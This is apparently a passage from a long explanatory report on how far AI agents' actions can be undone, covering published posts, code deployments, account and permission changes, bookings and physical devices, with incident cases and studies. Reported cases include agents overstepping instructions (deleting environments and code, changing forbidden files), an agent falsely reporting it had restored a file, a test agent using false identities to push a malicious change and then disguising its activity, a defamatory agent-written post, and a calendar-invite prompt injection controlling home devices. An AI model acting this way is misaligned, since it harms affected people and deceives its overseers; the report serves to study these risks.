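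It isn't certain that the agent acted alone. Shambaugh puts the chance that it did at 75 per cent, with 20 per cent for an operator who directed or approved the attack and 5 per cent for a person posing as an agent. GitHub's records show activity day and night for 59 hours, with the attack eight hours in. That points to automation, but the operator could have sent instructions at any time. Nobody has verified the operator's statement, which includes the words "I did tell it what to say", presumably with a "not" missing. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* refers to an "alleged" agent and notes that people had recently posed as agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents.

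Whether the operator wanted this post published makes little difference to Shambaugh's reputation, but it matters for prevention. If the operator did want it published, requiring their approval for each post would not have stopped it.

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that an agent in its cyber security tests had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. In AISI's *Incident Report*, this is the most serious of 19 unsanctioned actions, which occurred in 10 of 122 test runs.

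AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters, so the tests are weak evidence about products on sale. AISI also can't yet tell when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. AISI and GitHub removed what the agents had left behind and notified the users the agents had contacted, and the investigation found no resulting real-world harm. The notices were at least as important as the removal, because someone who learns that a helpful stranger was a test agent can go back and check anything they accepted from it.

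### Commitments made in a company's name

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's statements predates today's agents. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's policy, on a page that the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within a week, without success. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline would update it, but that correction could help only later customers.

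In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held the airline responsible for everything on its website and saw no reason why customers should check one part of it against another. He awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. (The two fares listed in the decision add up to $10 more than the total it uses, so Moffatt seems to have been slightly short-changed.)

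The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, because it had carelessly given false information and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money. Rivers did not decide that the chatbot's answer had become a term of the contract, so the ruling does not establish that a chatbot's promise binds the company. Moffatt would have received about the same amount on either ground, but a customer who read the answer and then stayed at home would have had no loss to claim for.

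When an agent sends or accepts an offer, the result may be a binding contract even if no person reviewed it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, allows "electronic agents" to form contracts this way. The drafters had simpler software in mind, but their definition is broad enough to cover a language model with an email account. The Act lets individuals avoid the effects of certain errors they make when dealing with a company's automated system. A company whose own system made the error has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which mostly helps when the other side knew, or should have known, that something was wrong. A car offered for £1 is an obvious mistake, but a flat offered for £900 instead of £1,000 probably isn't.

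### When a correction is enough

Email is less dangerous than all this can make it sound. Most emails an agent sends in an office are presumably reminders, status updates and answers to simple questions. If it gives six colleagues the wrong time for a meeting, it can send all six a correction, and each loses a minute. Having a person approve every such message would waste more time than the errors do.

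The argument is much weaker for a public post, because the author doesn't know who has read it. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, usually where someone had linked directly to the agent's post rather than to his reply or the full discussion. Commenters are not a representative sample of readers, but the attack and the reply were still reaching different people.

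Corrections can also mislead readers. The news site Ars Technica published an article about the story containing quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. It withdrew the article and admitted the fabrication, and its reporter apologised. Shambaugh thinks accountability worked here, because readers knew whom to blame. But some people took the notice that the story "did not meet our standards" to mean that the attack itself hadn't happened. Shambaugh asked the site to restore the text and state exactly what had been wrong with it.

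A quick correction helps if it arrives before the reader acts. Shambaugh already knew how OpenClaw agents worked and spent hours the same day writing his reply, which he says has succeeded "for now". Someone who was on holiday, or had never heard of such agents, would have started much later. OpenAI also reacted quickly, but the contestants acted first. The time available may shrink further as companies let agents read their incoming mail. If a supplier's agent receives an order for 500 chairs instead of 50 and immediately passes it to the factory, a correction ten minutes later would count as a cancellation and might incur a fee.

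Whether anyone acted on a false statement can also matter in court. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a court in the US state of Georgia ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a radio host had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist soon established that the claim was untrue and never published it, and the radio host could not show the kind of loss that Moffatt could. The court also gave weight to OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes.

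A small audience and a quick response can limit how far disclosed information spreads, but they can't undo the disclosure. An operator could therefore let an agent send routine internal messages freely and hold back anything that is public, includes an attachment for an outsider or quotes a price. In Wang and colleagues' tests of defences taken from incident reports, five current models caused no harm when a user had to confirm the action. That is encouraging, but an operator who answers "dont ask me" has no such protection. A delay before sending takes less effort but, like Railway's 48-hour window, is useless if nobody checks in time.

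Deleting published material afterwards also needs care. In AISI's tests, when people publicly challenged the malicious pull request, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete MJ Rathbun's account, to preserve a public record of the attack. If a false statement has already spread, a prominent correction on the original page may help the victim more than deleting the statement. Private material should come down at once, but the owner needs a restricted copy to work out whom to warn.

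## Changes to live software, accounts and access

Programmers have kept old versions of their code for decades, usually in a system designed for undoing changes, so an agent's edits to source code are easier to reverse than a message it has published. Editing code is one of the best-protected kinds of work an agent can do. There is much less protection against what a faulty program does to customers while it is running.

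### From an edit to a customer's order

Suppose an online shop asks a coding agent to clean up the code that calculates discounts. The agent first edits files on a developer's computer. The developer can discard these edits by returning to the last commit in Git. But if the files already contained uncommitted work, the agent may have overwritten it, and Git has no copy.

When an agent commits its edits, Git keeps both the old and the new version. Merging the commit adds it to the main version that the whole team builds on. The team can still undo the change with a commit that reverses it, but if colleagues have since edited the same lines, someone may have to reconcile their edits with the reversal.

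Deployment copies the merged code to the servers that customers use. If the new version causes problems, the team can roll back to the previous one, often within minutes, because many hosting services keep recent versions ready. Phone apps are harder to fix because the company usually has to publish another version and wait for people to install it. At many companies, a merge starts the deployment automatically, so an agent with permission to merge can change the live product even without access to the servers.

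Rolling back a program after customers have used it does not undo the orders they placed at the prices it displayed, the charges it made to their cards, the emails it sent them or the data it wrote to the database.

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a case in which the rollback worked. A developer asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to patch a live program on Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs code on Cloudflare's servers, and told it to add new code without modifying existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. Separately, it added a software library without checking that the library would run on Cloudflare. The live program crashed and stayed down until an emergency rollback. The developer reported losing several hours to debugging. The agent also claimed that it had restored the configuration file and that a comparison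 of the two versions showed no changes, but the changes were still there.

### Forty minutes of wrong prices

Suppose the shop's agent makes a mistake that applies a 10 per cent discount twice. An item that should cost £18 after the discount goes on sale for £16.20. The faulty version goes live at 12:00, somebody notices at 12:30, and the team finishes rolling back at 12:40. At 50 orders a minute, the shop has by then taken 2,000 orders at the wrong price. The rollback corrects the price for later customers, but the shop still has to settle the orders it has already taken.

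If each order contained one such item, the shop has lost £3,600, which it may decide to absorb. It could instead cancel the orders it hasn't shipped, if its terms and the law allow, but that would annoy those customers. If the error had overcharged people, the shop would owe up to 2,000 refunds. A script could send most of them, but staff would have to handle cases where the customer paid with a voucher or had already returned the item. If one order in ten needed six minutes of staff time, 20 hours of work would remain after the code was fixed.

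Restoring the database to its state at 11:59 would erase the orders too, but customers would still have their confirmation emails and the shop would still have their money. The faulty prices may also have reached the accounts, the loyalty scheme and the stock system, which would each need a separate correction.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) pairs each external commitment an agent makes with a reconciliation path that has an owner. For the shop, this could mean recording which version of the program priced each order and deciding in advance who settles mistakes. Finding the 2,000 orders would then take one database query. Without that record, staff would have to work from timestamps, which are unreliable if some servers switched versions earlier than others.

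The shop could also have reduced the number of orders it had to settle. If it had first released the change to 5 per cent of customers, the same 40 minutes would have produced about 100 wrong orders. With a release to all customers, an alarm that triggered a rollback within four minutes would have limited the wrong orders to 200. These precautions work equally well against human programmers' mistakes, which is one reason many software teams already use them.

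### Migrations, rewritten history and packages

A rollback works only if the old program can still run, and a database migration can prevent that. A migration changes the structure of a database, for example by adding or removing a column in a table. Suppose the shop stores each order's full price and discount in separate columns, and the agent replaces them with a single column for the final price. If the team then rolls back the program, the old version will try to read two columns that no longer exist.

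A reverse migration can recreate the columns, but they will be empty. The shop can't tell from the final price alone whether a customer paid £18 for a discounted £20 item or for an £18 item at full price. It would have to fill the columns from a backup, which won't include orders placed since it was made. Ruby on Rails, a popular tool for building websites, has an error called `IrreversibleMigration` for changes that can't be reversed.

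The team can avoid most of this danger by adding the new column first, writing to both the old and new columns for a few weeks, and deleting the old one when nobody expects to need it again. An agent told to finish the whole change in one session can't follow that schedule, so the person assigning the work has to split it into separate tasks.

Rewriting version history can usually be undone. A forced push in Git replaces a shared branch with the version on one computer, and can drop colleagues' commits from it. Those commits normally remain for a while in the colleagues' own copies. Git also keeps a local log of where each branch used to point, with entries for dropped commits kept for 30 days by default. A colleague who notices in time can restore the commits. Hosting sites such as GitHub can block forced pushes to important branches.

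Uncommitted work has none of this protection. In another case from Al Hasan and Biswas, an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code during an eight-hour session and added 555 lines that did not work. The developer reported that 23 days of work had been compromised. The paper gives this case its highest severity score. Whether the loss was irreversible depends on how much of the code the developer had committed, which the paper doesn't specify.

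Published packages are the hardest of these to take back. A package is software that other programs can download and install, often automatically. Its publisher can withdraw it from the registry but can't remove it from computers that have already installed it. Registries also restrict withdrawal, because it can break other people's software. npm, the main registry for JavaScript, generally lets publishers remove a package within 72 hours of publication if no other public package depends on it. It adopted such limits after a developer withdrew a tiny package called left-pad in 2016 and broke many unrelated projects. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a model under test published a malicious package that was online for about an hour and ran on 15 systems outside the test.

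### Kiro and the AWS disruption

In mid-December 2025, engineers at AWS let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a system that customers use. The system was then interrupted for 13 hours, according to the Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. The article relies on four unnamed people, who said Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", roughly the setup in which the system runs.

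Amazon confirmed the disruption but disputed the explanation, blaming user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and saying the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. The disruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, and only in one of the company's 39 regions. Palyekar, Sultan and Ghosh reported that an Amazon spokesperson told Reuters this was one of its two regions in mainland China. Amazon said it had received no customer inquiries about the interruption.

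The two accounts conflict less than Amazon's tone suggests. In its published reply, Amazon calls the interruption brief without giving a duration, and doesn't address the report that Kiro chose to delete the environment. An overly broad role made the deletion possible, and Kiro may still have chosen to carry it out. Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". The newspaper also reported that the engineers didn't need the usual approval from a second person. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production, which suggests that it saw the missing check as part of the problem.

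Employees also told the Financial Times that another of Amazon's AI tools had caused an earlier disruption. Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

AWS restored Cost Explorer, and none of these reports mentions lost data. Some customers couldn't check their spending for a time, which was probably a minor nuisance for most of them. A far worse AWS outage in October 2025 lasted 15 hours and took ChatGPT and other services offline. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* notes that Amazon blamed the October outage on a bug in its automation software. This supports Amazon's argument that the danger comes from what a tool has permission to change. But broad permissions are riskier for an agent, because it can choose a deletion that nobody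 planned, while ordinary automation follows steps that a programmer wrote in advance.

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports four high-severity incidents on Amazon's shopping website in one week in March 2026, including a six-hour failure that kept shoppers from checking out. According to the Financial Times, an internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before the staff meeting about them.

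Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved code written by AI. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon didn't say in its statement whether this was the six-hour failure. If Amazon is right, a person made the change, so the case is weak evidence about agents' actions. But it does show that having a person carry out each step offers little protection if that person trusts the agent's advice.

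NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that Amazon then began a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, with two reviews and documentation for each change. Amazon denies adding approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. The report and the denial could both be true if the reviews apply to every change to those systems, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

### 547 incidents with coding assistants

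To look for a broader pattern, Al Hasan and Biswas searched users' public problem reports on GitHub for cases in which a coding assistant did harm during ordinary work, without an attacker.

The researchers considered 19 systems but dropped six agent frameworks whose reports were mostly about interface bugs and similar problems. They extracted 16,586 reports from the repositories of the other 13, which included Claude Code. Three open language models voted on which of these described a safety failure, leaving 789. The lead researcher and two trained annotators read those and confirmed 547, discarding setup errors, feature requests and bugs with no operational effect.

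| Consequence | Incidents | Share of the 547 |
|---|---|---|
| System degradation | 411 | 75.1 per cent |
| Data loss | 170 | 31.1 per cent |
| Security breach | 101 | 18.5 per cent |
| Financial loss | 48 | 8.8 per cent |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because one incident can have several consequences. They don't measure how often coding assistants fail, because users whose assistants worked well had no reason to file a report. The incidents come mostly from a few popular tools, and companies that deal with failures internally are probably underrepresented. The paper's monthly figures run from June 2025 to January 2026, so many of the models involved are no longer current.

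For the same reason, the study can't establish which tasks are riskiest. Fixing bugs and setting up systems account for more than 65 per cent of the incidents, and about two-thirds of the failures in each were of high or critical severity. The paper concludes that the risk of catastrophic failure grows with an agent's freedom to change things. That is plausible, but these tasks may account for most of the incidents because developers use agents for them more often.

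Some of the labels are less precise than the percentages suggest. The paper illustrates loss of functionality with an agent that relied on notes eight days out of date and planned to replace a login system that already worked. The agent wrote that it "would have broken a working production system", so this appears to have been a near miss. The financial loss label is also imprecise. The paper attributes these losses mainly to agents setting up more computing resources than a task needed, but only two of the 547 incidents are labeled as such, far too few to explain 48 losses.

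The severity scores can't be used to count irreversible actions either. The annotators put 150 incidents in the top category, which the paper defines as "immediate, irreversible harm". One of its examples is $2,400 wasted on cloud computing, but that bill built up over six months, and the provider might have refunded some of it. The scores are probably a better guide to how bad an outcome was than to whether anyone could undo it.

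Al Hasan and Biswas recommend narrower permissions, saved checkpoints and human approval for sensitive operations. A checkpoint would have helped the developer on Cloudflare but would not have reduced the cloud bill.

### Which account changes can be switched back

A developer asked Claude Code to set up a database on Microsoft's Azure service for a 35 MB development dataset. The agent chose a database meant for large companies, at $375 a month, and created duplicates of other services without warning the developer about the cost. By the paper's estimate, the whole setup should have cost about $30. The developer could have switched to a cheaper database at any time, but learned of the cost only when the bill arrived. At $375 a month, a spending alert set at $50 would have gone off within about four days.

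Owners can normally reverse a change to a subscription plan or a permission, but the reversal may not restore the earlier state exactly. If an agent moves a company to a smaller plan, the provider may delete files that exceed the new storage limit. Switching back may also cost more if the company's old price is no longer available.

Other changes start a clock or depend on someone else's consent.

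| Change | Who can reverse it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Permission granted or removed | An administrator | None, if an administrator still has access |
| Encryption key deleted on AWS | An authorised user, by cancelling the deletion | 7 to 30 days, chosen when scheduling it |
| Employee's account deleted in Google Workspace | An administrator | 20 days |
| .com domain name deleted | The former holder, through the registrar and usually for a fee | Usually 30 days |
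| Airline fare cancelled | The airline, if it agrees | No general right |

Deleting an encryption key leaves the data in place but makes it unreadable. It can also make the backups unreadable, because they are often encrypted with the same key. AWS imposes a waiting period before it deletes a key. Nobody can use the key during that time, so a program that needs it should fail and alert its owner. But if the key protects an archive that nobody opens for a year, there may be no warning before the key is deleted. A disk already in use can also keep working until someone disconnects it, which may be after the key is deleted.

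Releasing a company's domain name can cause harm long after its website goes down. Once the recovery period ends, anyone can register the name and receive email sent to the company's old addresses. That email may include password-reset links for accounts that staff opened with those addresses, so the new holder could take over accounts that the agent never touched. The company could try to buy the name back, but the new holder can refuse.

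Some providers delete a closed account's contents immediately, while others keep them for weeks. An agent may be unable to tell which will happen from the tool's description, which might be only "close account". Suspending the account first, where the provider allows it, has much of the same effect and leaves time for someone to object.

### After access is withdrawn

Restoring a permission to its earlier setting does not undo what happened while it was changed. Suppose an agent needs to send a contractor one file and opens a whole customer folder to anyone with the link. Two hours later, an employee notices and restricts access again. Anyone who downloaded the files in that time still has them.

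Access logs can show the company who opened the folder, but only if it was already keeping them. If the log shows that only the contractor opened it, the company has one person to contact. Without a log, the company may have to treat every customer whose data was in the folder as affected.

Someone who had administrator rights for two hours could also have created another account, issued a new credential or set a mailbox to forward copies of every message. Removing the original permission doesn't undo those changes, and some systems let a person who is already logged in continue until the session expires. A proper clean-up includes ending open sessions and checking for changes made while the person had access.

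Al Hasan and Biswas describe an agent that exposed credentials without changing any permissions. A user had asked it to find out why part of a web service was returning an authorisation error. The agent searched the user's computer, took live credentials from a configuration file and included them in a request, which left them in an outside service's logs. The owner would have had to replace the credentials and check whether anyone had already used them.

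Removing access can be hard to reverse too. If an agent wrongly blocks one employee, an administrator can restore the account in a minute, though the employee may have missed a deadline. If it removes the last administrator, nobody in the company can undo the change, and the provider may take days to verify who owns the account. This supports Waghmare and Sufi's rule that an agent should ask before every change to access, even though most such changes are easy to reverse.

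The rule is a burden for a company with 5,000 employees, which changes permissions all day. A reasonable exception might let an agent grant a standard set of permissions that expire after a day. But the expiry only limits how long a mistake lasts, so the exception should not cover access to anything confidential.

### Changing a booking

When an agent cancels a booking, the same price may not be available again. Suppose a traveller asks an agent to move a flight from Friday to Saturday. The agent cancels the Friday ticket, which cost £90 three months ago, and then finds that Saturday is full. The Friday seat is still on sale, but now for £260. If the traveller rebooks it, the mistake costs them £170 if the airline refunds the old ticket in full, or £260 if the old fare was non-refundable.

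Airline staff can sometimes reinstate a cancelled booking, but they don't have to. For flights booked at least a week ahead, US rules require airlines either to let customers cancel within 24 hours of booking without a penalty or to hold the fare for 24 hours without payment. If the airline allows cancellation, a traveller can undo an agent's mistaken booking within that time, but the rules don't require the airline to reverse a mistaken cancellation.

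The 547 incidents can't be used to estimate how often agents make such mistakes, because a traveller who loses a seat would complain to the airline or the agent's provider, not in a coding tool's GitHub repository. The agent would prevent this mistake if it first checked that Saturday has seats, then showed the traveller the full cost of changing, and cancelled the Friday ticket only after the airline had confirmed the new one. A direct exchange, if the airline offers one, is safer still, because the traveller normally keeps the old seat if the change fails.

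## Control of physical equipment

An agent controls physical equipment by sending a tool call, much as it does to change a booking. The call operates a motor, valve, heater or lock, and its effects can remain even after the software is corrected. Assistants already control lights and heating in ordinary homes. Language models have also designed experiments for laboratory robots and programmed a robot dog, but those were demonstrations with staff close by.

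### From a tool call to a boiler

Suppose someone tells an agent that the living room is cold. The agent sends a server the thermostat's identifier and a target of 22°C, and the server passes the command through the home platform to the thermostat. The thermostat, a small controller, compares the target with the temperature it measures and, if the room is colder, closes a switch that starts the boiler.

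After an agent sets a thermostat to 22°C, the thermostat keeps the room near that temperature using its own sensor, even if the agent has shut down. It also holds a wrong target until someone changes it.

Several parts of this chain can stop a bad command. The server can block a whole type of action, such as unlocking doors. The thermostat can reject a target outside its range, so a model that mistakenly sends 72°C instead of 72°F gets an error. The boiler normally has a cut-out that stops the burner if the water overheats, regardless of the thermostat's signal. The cut-out is the most dependable of these protections because it responds to the water's temperature and no message from the agent can switch it off.

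Fixed limits block only commands that are wrong in any house. A target of 30°C is within many thermostats' range but could be dangerous for a baby asleep in the room.

The result an agent receives can also be misleading. A controller may report that it accepted a command to close a valve when the valve has stuck half open, and without a flow sensor the agent would tell the user that the water is off. If the connection drops, the agent may not know whether a command was carried out, as with payments. Sending "dispense 2 millilitres" again can then double the dose, though repeating a command like "set to 22°C" has no further effect.

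Attacks on supermarket fridges in autumn 2026 show what happens when these limits are weak, although no agents are known to have been involved. Hackers took over refrigeration systems in several European countries and raised the temperatures, spoiling food worth millions of euros. The Korea Times' *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know* (2026) reports that the attackers used outdated controllers that were open to the internet, some with default passwords, and that experts saw no evidence of AI. France later blamed Iran, according to *The supermarket fridge hack exposes the cracks in tech vision* (Charles, 2026).

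A butcher in Athens said that someone had set one of his refrigeration units to 150°C. His staff noticed when their shift started at 4 a.m., and the meat was unharmed, but a technician needed two hours to regain control. The controller could safely have rejected the setting, because a butcher's refrigerator never needs to be that hot. If it accepted the setting from a hacker, it would presumably accept it from an AI agent with the same access.

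### Which physical effects are reversible

Turning a light off undoes turning it on, apart from the electricity it used. A thermostat change is nearly as easy to reverse after an hour, but not after a week in January if the pipes have frozen. With physical equipment, the time available to undo an action often depends on how fast something warms, leaks or moves.

An agent that switches off a freezer can spoil the food inside. According to US food-safety guidance, a full freezer keeps food safe for about 48 hours without power if the door stays shut, and a refrigerator for about four. If an agent switches off a full freezer on Monday morning, the household has until about Wednesday morning to notice. If they don't notice until Friday, they can turn the freezer back on but will still have to throw the food away.

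| Effect | Example | What recovery takes |
|---|---|---|
| Changed setting | A light or thermostat | Changing it back before anything else suffers |
| Consumed material | A chemical mixed into the wrong solution | Buying more, unless the sample was unique |
| Damaged equipment | A pump that has run dry | Repair or replacement, and the wait for it |
| Released substance | Water through a ceiling, or gas into a room | Stopping the flow and cleaning up what has spread |
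| Injury | A hand caught by a robot arm | Treatment and compensation, which may leave lasting harm |

A laboratory cannot unmix two liquids that have reacted, but it can buy more if they cost only a few dollars. If a mistake ruins a patient's only tissue sample, the patient might need another operation.

Waghmare and Sufi's rule that an agent should ask every time also covers changes to physical state. Read literally, it would require an assistant to ask for confirmation when a user tells it to turn on a lamp, although the rule makes more sense for a gas valve.

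### Homes

Home control is the only use of physical equipment in this section that ordinary customers already have. Google's *Gemini for Home* gives the example of a user who asks the assistant in one sentence to dim the lights and set the temperature. Amazon's assistant Alexa+ can turn on the air conditioning when someone says a room is too hot, as Shivam explains in *How smart home is becoming interface between AI agents and physical world*.

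In September 2026, Google opened its home platform to other companies' agents, including Claude, through a service called Home MCP. Agents can list a home's devices, read their current state and history, and operate them. Digital Trends' *Your Google Home can now take orders from Claude* describes it as an early-access service for US customers who are on a $20-a-month plan and set up a project on Google's cloud. The owner has to authorise each agent, according to Tom's Guide's *Google just made a huge smart home move*.

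Google doesn't let these outside agents unlock doors. A firm limit is sensible here because locking the door again doesn't remove someone who has already come in. Google's earlier rule for its own assistant was less strict. It required a second check by the user before a device unlocked a door, but Chrome Unboxed reported that manufacturers could let users turn the check off after reading a warning. Google still warns that connecting an agent can cause "unexpected or even undesired behavior".

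The block applies only to commands sent through Google. Many enthusiasts use Home Assistant, a program that runs on a server in the house and controls devices from many manufacturers. In *I let Claude audit my messy Home Assistant setup*, Bhutani (2026) describes connecting Claude to his own home through Home Assistant to help with maintenance. If a lock is connected to both systems, an agent that can't open it through Google may still be able to open it through Home Assistant, depending on which devices and controls the owner has made available to the agent.

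Someone outside a household can also trigger its devices. In a controlled test in 2025, researchers used text in a calendar invitation to make Google's Gemini turn lights on and off, raise blinds and start a boiler, according to INCIBE's *Smart home hacked using Gemini AI* (2025).

### An automated laboratory

The best-documented laboratory example comes from OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company that runs a robotic laboratory in Boston. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports that the model helped cut the cost of making a protein by 40 per cent. Cell-free synthesis uses the contents of broken-up bacteria instead of living cells. The many ingredients affect one another, so finding a cheap recipe takes many trials.

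In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe a laboratory in which GPT-5 designed experiments and robots ran them. GPT-5 specified what should go into each of the 384 small wells on a plastic plate. A program checked the layout and experimental controls, whether the volumes were permitted, and whether the laboratory had the ingredients. Other software turned approved designs into instructions for the robots, which filled the wells, incubated the plates and measured the protein. The results went back to GPT-5, which designed the next round.

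GPT-5 could choose recipes but could not control where a robot arm moved. Ginkgo's staff wrote the protocols that ran the machines, a job the researchers deliberately did not give the model. People also prepared and loaded the materials, and the team decided which of the new ingredients the model suggested to buy.

Over six rounds in six months, the laboratory ran 480 plates with 29,527 different mixtures. The paper also gives totals of more than 580 plates and 36,000 mixtures without explaining the difference. The cheapest recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, compared with $698 for the previous record, and produced 27 per cent more protein per litre. Staff also contributed to these gains. After the third round, they improved the DNA and the bacterial extract, and gave GPT-5 internet access and the paper describing the record recipe.

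The researchers found serious design errors in only two of the 480 plates. In one, GPT-5 changed a fixed volume to make room for other ingredients, so the wells received more than the intended 20 microlitres. The team then added a check to prevent this. In the other, the model's code divided by a million instead of a thousand when converting units, and the wells received only two of the ingredients it was supposed to choose, both sugars. An error of the same size, a factor of a thousand, may have caused Lobstar Wilde's $250,000 transfer.

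The error cost little in the laboratory. At the record recipe's price of $1,676 per litre, the ingredients for a full plate cost about $13, excluding the plate and machine time.

Two errors in 480 is a good result for the whole system, but it doesn't measure how reliable GPT-5 was by itself, because the count excludes designs that failed validation. To allow for those failures, the researchers asked the model for twice as many designs as they needed. All of them worked for OpenAI or Ginkgo, which both benefit from a success. They chose a task with tiny volumes and a harmless product, a protein that glows green. A thousandfold error in the other direction, with a chemical that gives off heat, might damage equipment or hurt someone.

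Some agents may be handling reactive chemicals. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls, Anthropic found a group about moving containers of metallic sodium and reactive chemicals in laboratories. Sodium reacts violently with water and can start a fire. A model that rated the calls gave this group an average risk score of 4.8 out of 10, one of the highest among the published examples. The group's average autonomy score was only 2.9, which suggests that the agents were mostly following explicit instructions.

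Anthropic cautions that such calls may be simulated, and it can't see what happened afterward. Even a real call might only have updated an inventory or told a technician where to put a bottle. These calls are therefore a reason to ask laboratories what their agents do, but they aren't evidence that an agent has moved sodium.

### A robot dog and a beach ball

Robots are harder to control than a well plate because they move among people. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) randomly divided eight of the company's employees, none with much robotics experience, into two teams of four, one with Claude and one without. Each team had a day to connect to a four-legged robot, read its sensors, write a program to steer it and make it find and fetch a beach ball by itself.

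The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks both finished, Claude's team took about half as long. Its main advantage was in connecting to the robot and its sensors, where the other team followed wrong advice from the internet and eventually needed a hint. Neither team got its robot to fetch the ball by itself. With only two teams, one unusually good programmer could have caused much of the difference.

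The experiment also produced a near miss. Claude's team told its robot to walk forward at one metre per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away. The robot headed for the people sitting there until an organiser grabbed it and switched it off. Anthropic attributes the mistake to the team's arithmetic, so this isn't a clear case of agent error, even though Claude had written most of the control program.

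As with Grigorev's `terraform destroy`, an approval prompt might not have helped. The speed and duration were reasonable, and the command was dangerous only because of where the table stood. A program that stopped the robot whenever its sensors detected something within a metre would have been more useful. It would have to run on the robot or a nearby computer, because a language model can take several seconds to respond, and the robot could hit the table before then.

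By the following year, a newer model could do much of the work alone. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 most of the same programming tasks in three trials. A researcher connected the laptop, typed the first prompt and approved the commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, the model took under ten minutes, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 for the team without.

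Claude still couldn't fetch the ball. It got the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the starting point, but with too little control. People using a handheld controller succeeded by watching the ball drift and correcting each push. Claude was very fast at writing code for the robot but poor at handling an object that rolled away. Handling moving objects matters more than coding speed when an agent works near people or breakable things.

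Ilie and colleagues say the results don't mean language models have solved robotics. The robot could already walk, so Claude only had to use the manufacturer's controls. That also makes the result more relevant to other equipment, since many machines on sale accept simple commands from a computer.

### Few recorded accidents

There is very little public record of physical accidents caused by general-purpose agents. There appears to be no well-documented case in which an agent's command injured someone or seriously damaged equipment or a building. The examples above resulted in two wasted plates and a frightening moment in a warehouse, and the warehouse incident was probably a person's mistake.

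This is only mildly reassuring, because most agents have had no access to dangerous equipment. In the laboratory and the warehouse, trained staff set the agents' limits and could step in. Accidents at home may also go unnoticed. A family whose heating ran all weekend might see only a higher bill, and if three apps can control the thermostat, they may never learn which one caused it.

Accidents involving driverless cars and factory robots are poor evidence of how general-purpose AI agents would handle physical equipment. Those machines mostly run specialised software that engineers designed and tested for one job, while a general-purpose agent chooses among whatever tools its user has connected. A car's failure to recognise a cyclist, for example, is little evidence of whether Claude would misread a thermostat's units.

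Factories and power stations may not remain separate from AI agents for long. In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including the Australian Cyber Security Centre, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which covers AI in the systems that run such plants. It notes that engineers have used machine learning and statistical models in these systems for many years. It concentrates on machine learning, language models and agents because they raise more complex safety and security questions than older automation.

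Marcus Fowler, head of the security company Darktrace Federal, told SC Media that CISA's joint guidance on AI in operational technology (OT) urges caution about relying on language models for safety decisions, because the models are unpredictable and hard to explain (*CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems*). A plant could still use a model to explain an alarm to its operators, as long as a separate system decides when to shut down the machinery.

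## How often agents take irreversible actions

Nobody has measured how often AI agents do something irreversible by mistake. Anthropic has estimated what share of tool calls are irreversible, several groups have catalogued reported accidents, and others have tested whether agents cause damage on ordinary tasks. Their figures range from 0.8 per cent to 95 per cent, largely because each is a share of something different.

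### A million tool calls

The 0.8 per cent comes from Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy. The company took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, the interface through which other companies' software uses Claude. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the calls, so Claude classified each one from the instructions and conversation around it. About 8,000 calls appeared irreversible. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of all calls, and 80 per cent came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval.

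The article leaves the precise definition of an irreversible action to a technical appendix. Its one example, an email to a customer, suggests a fairly broad definition, but the classifier may lack the facts to apply it, because a single call rarely reveals whether a backup exists. For example, the request that deleted PocketOS's volume didn't show that Railway had another copy, so Claude would have had to guess whether the deletion could be undone.

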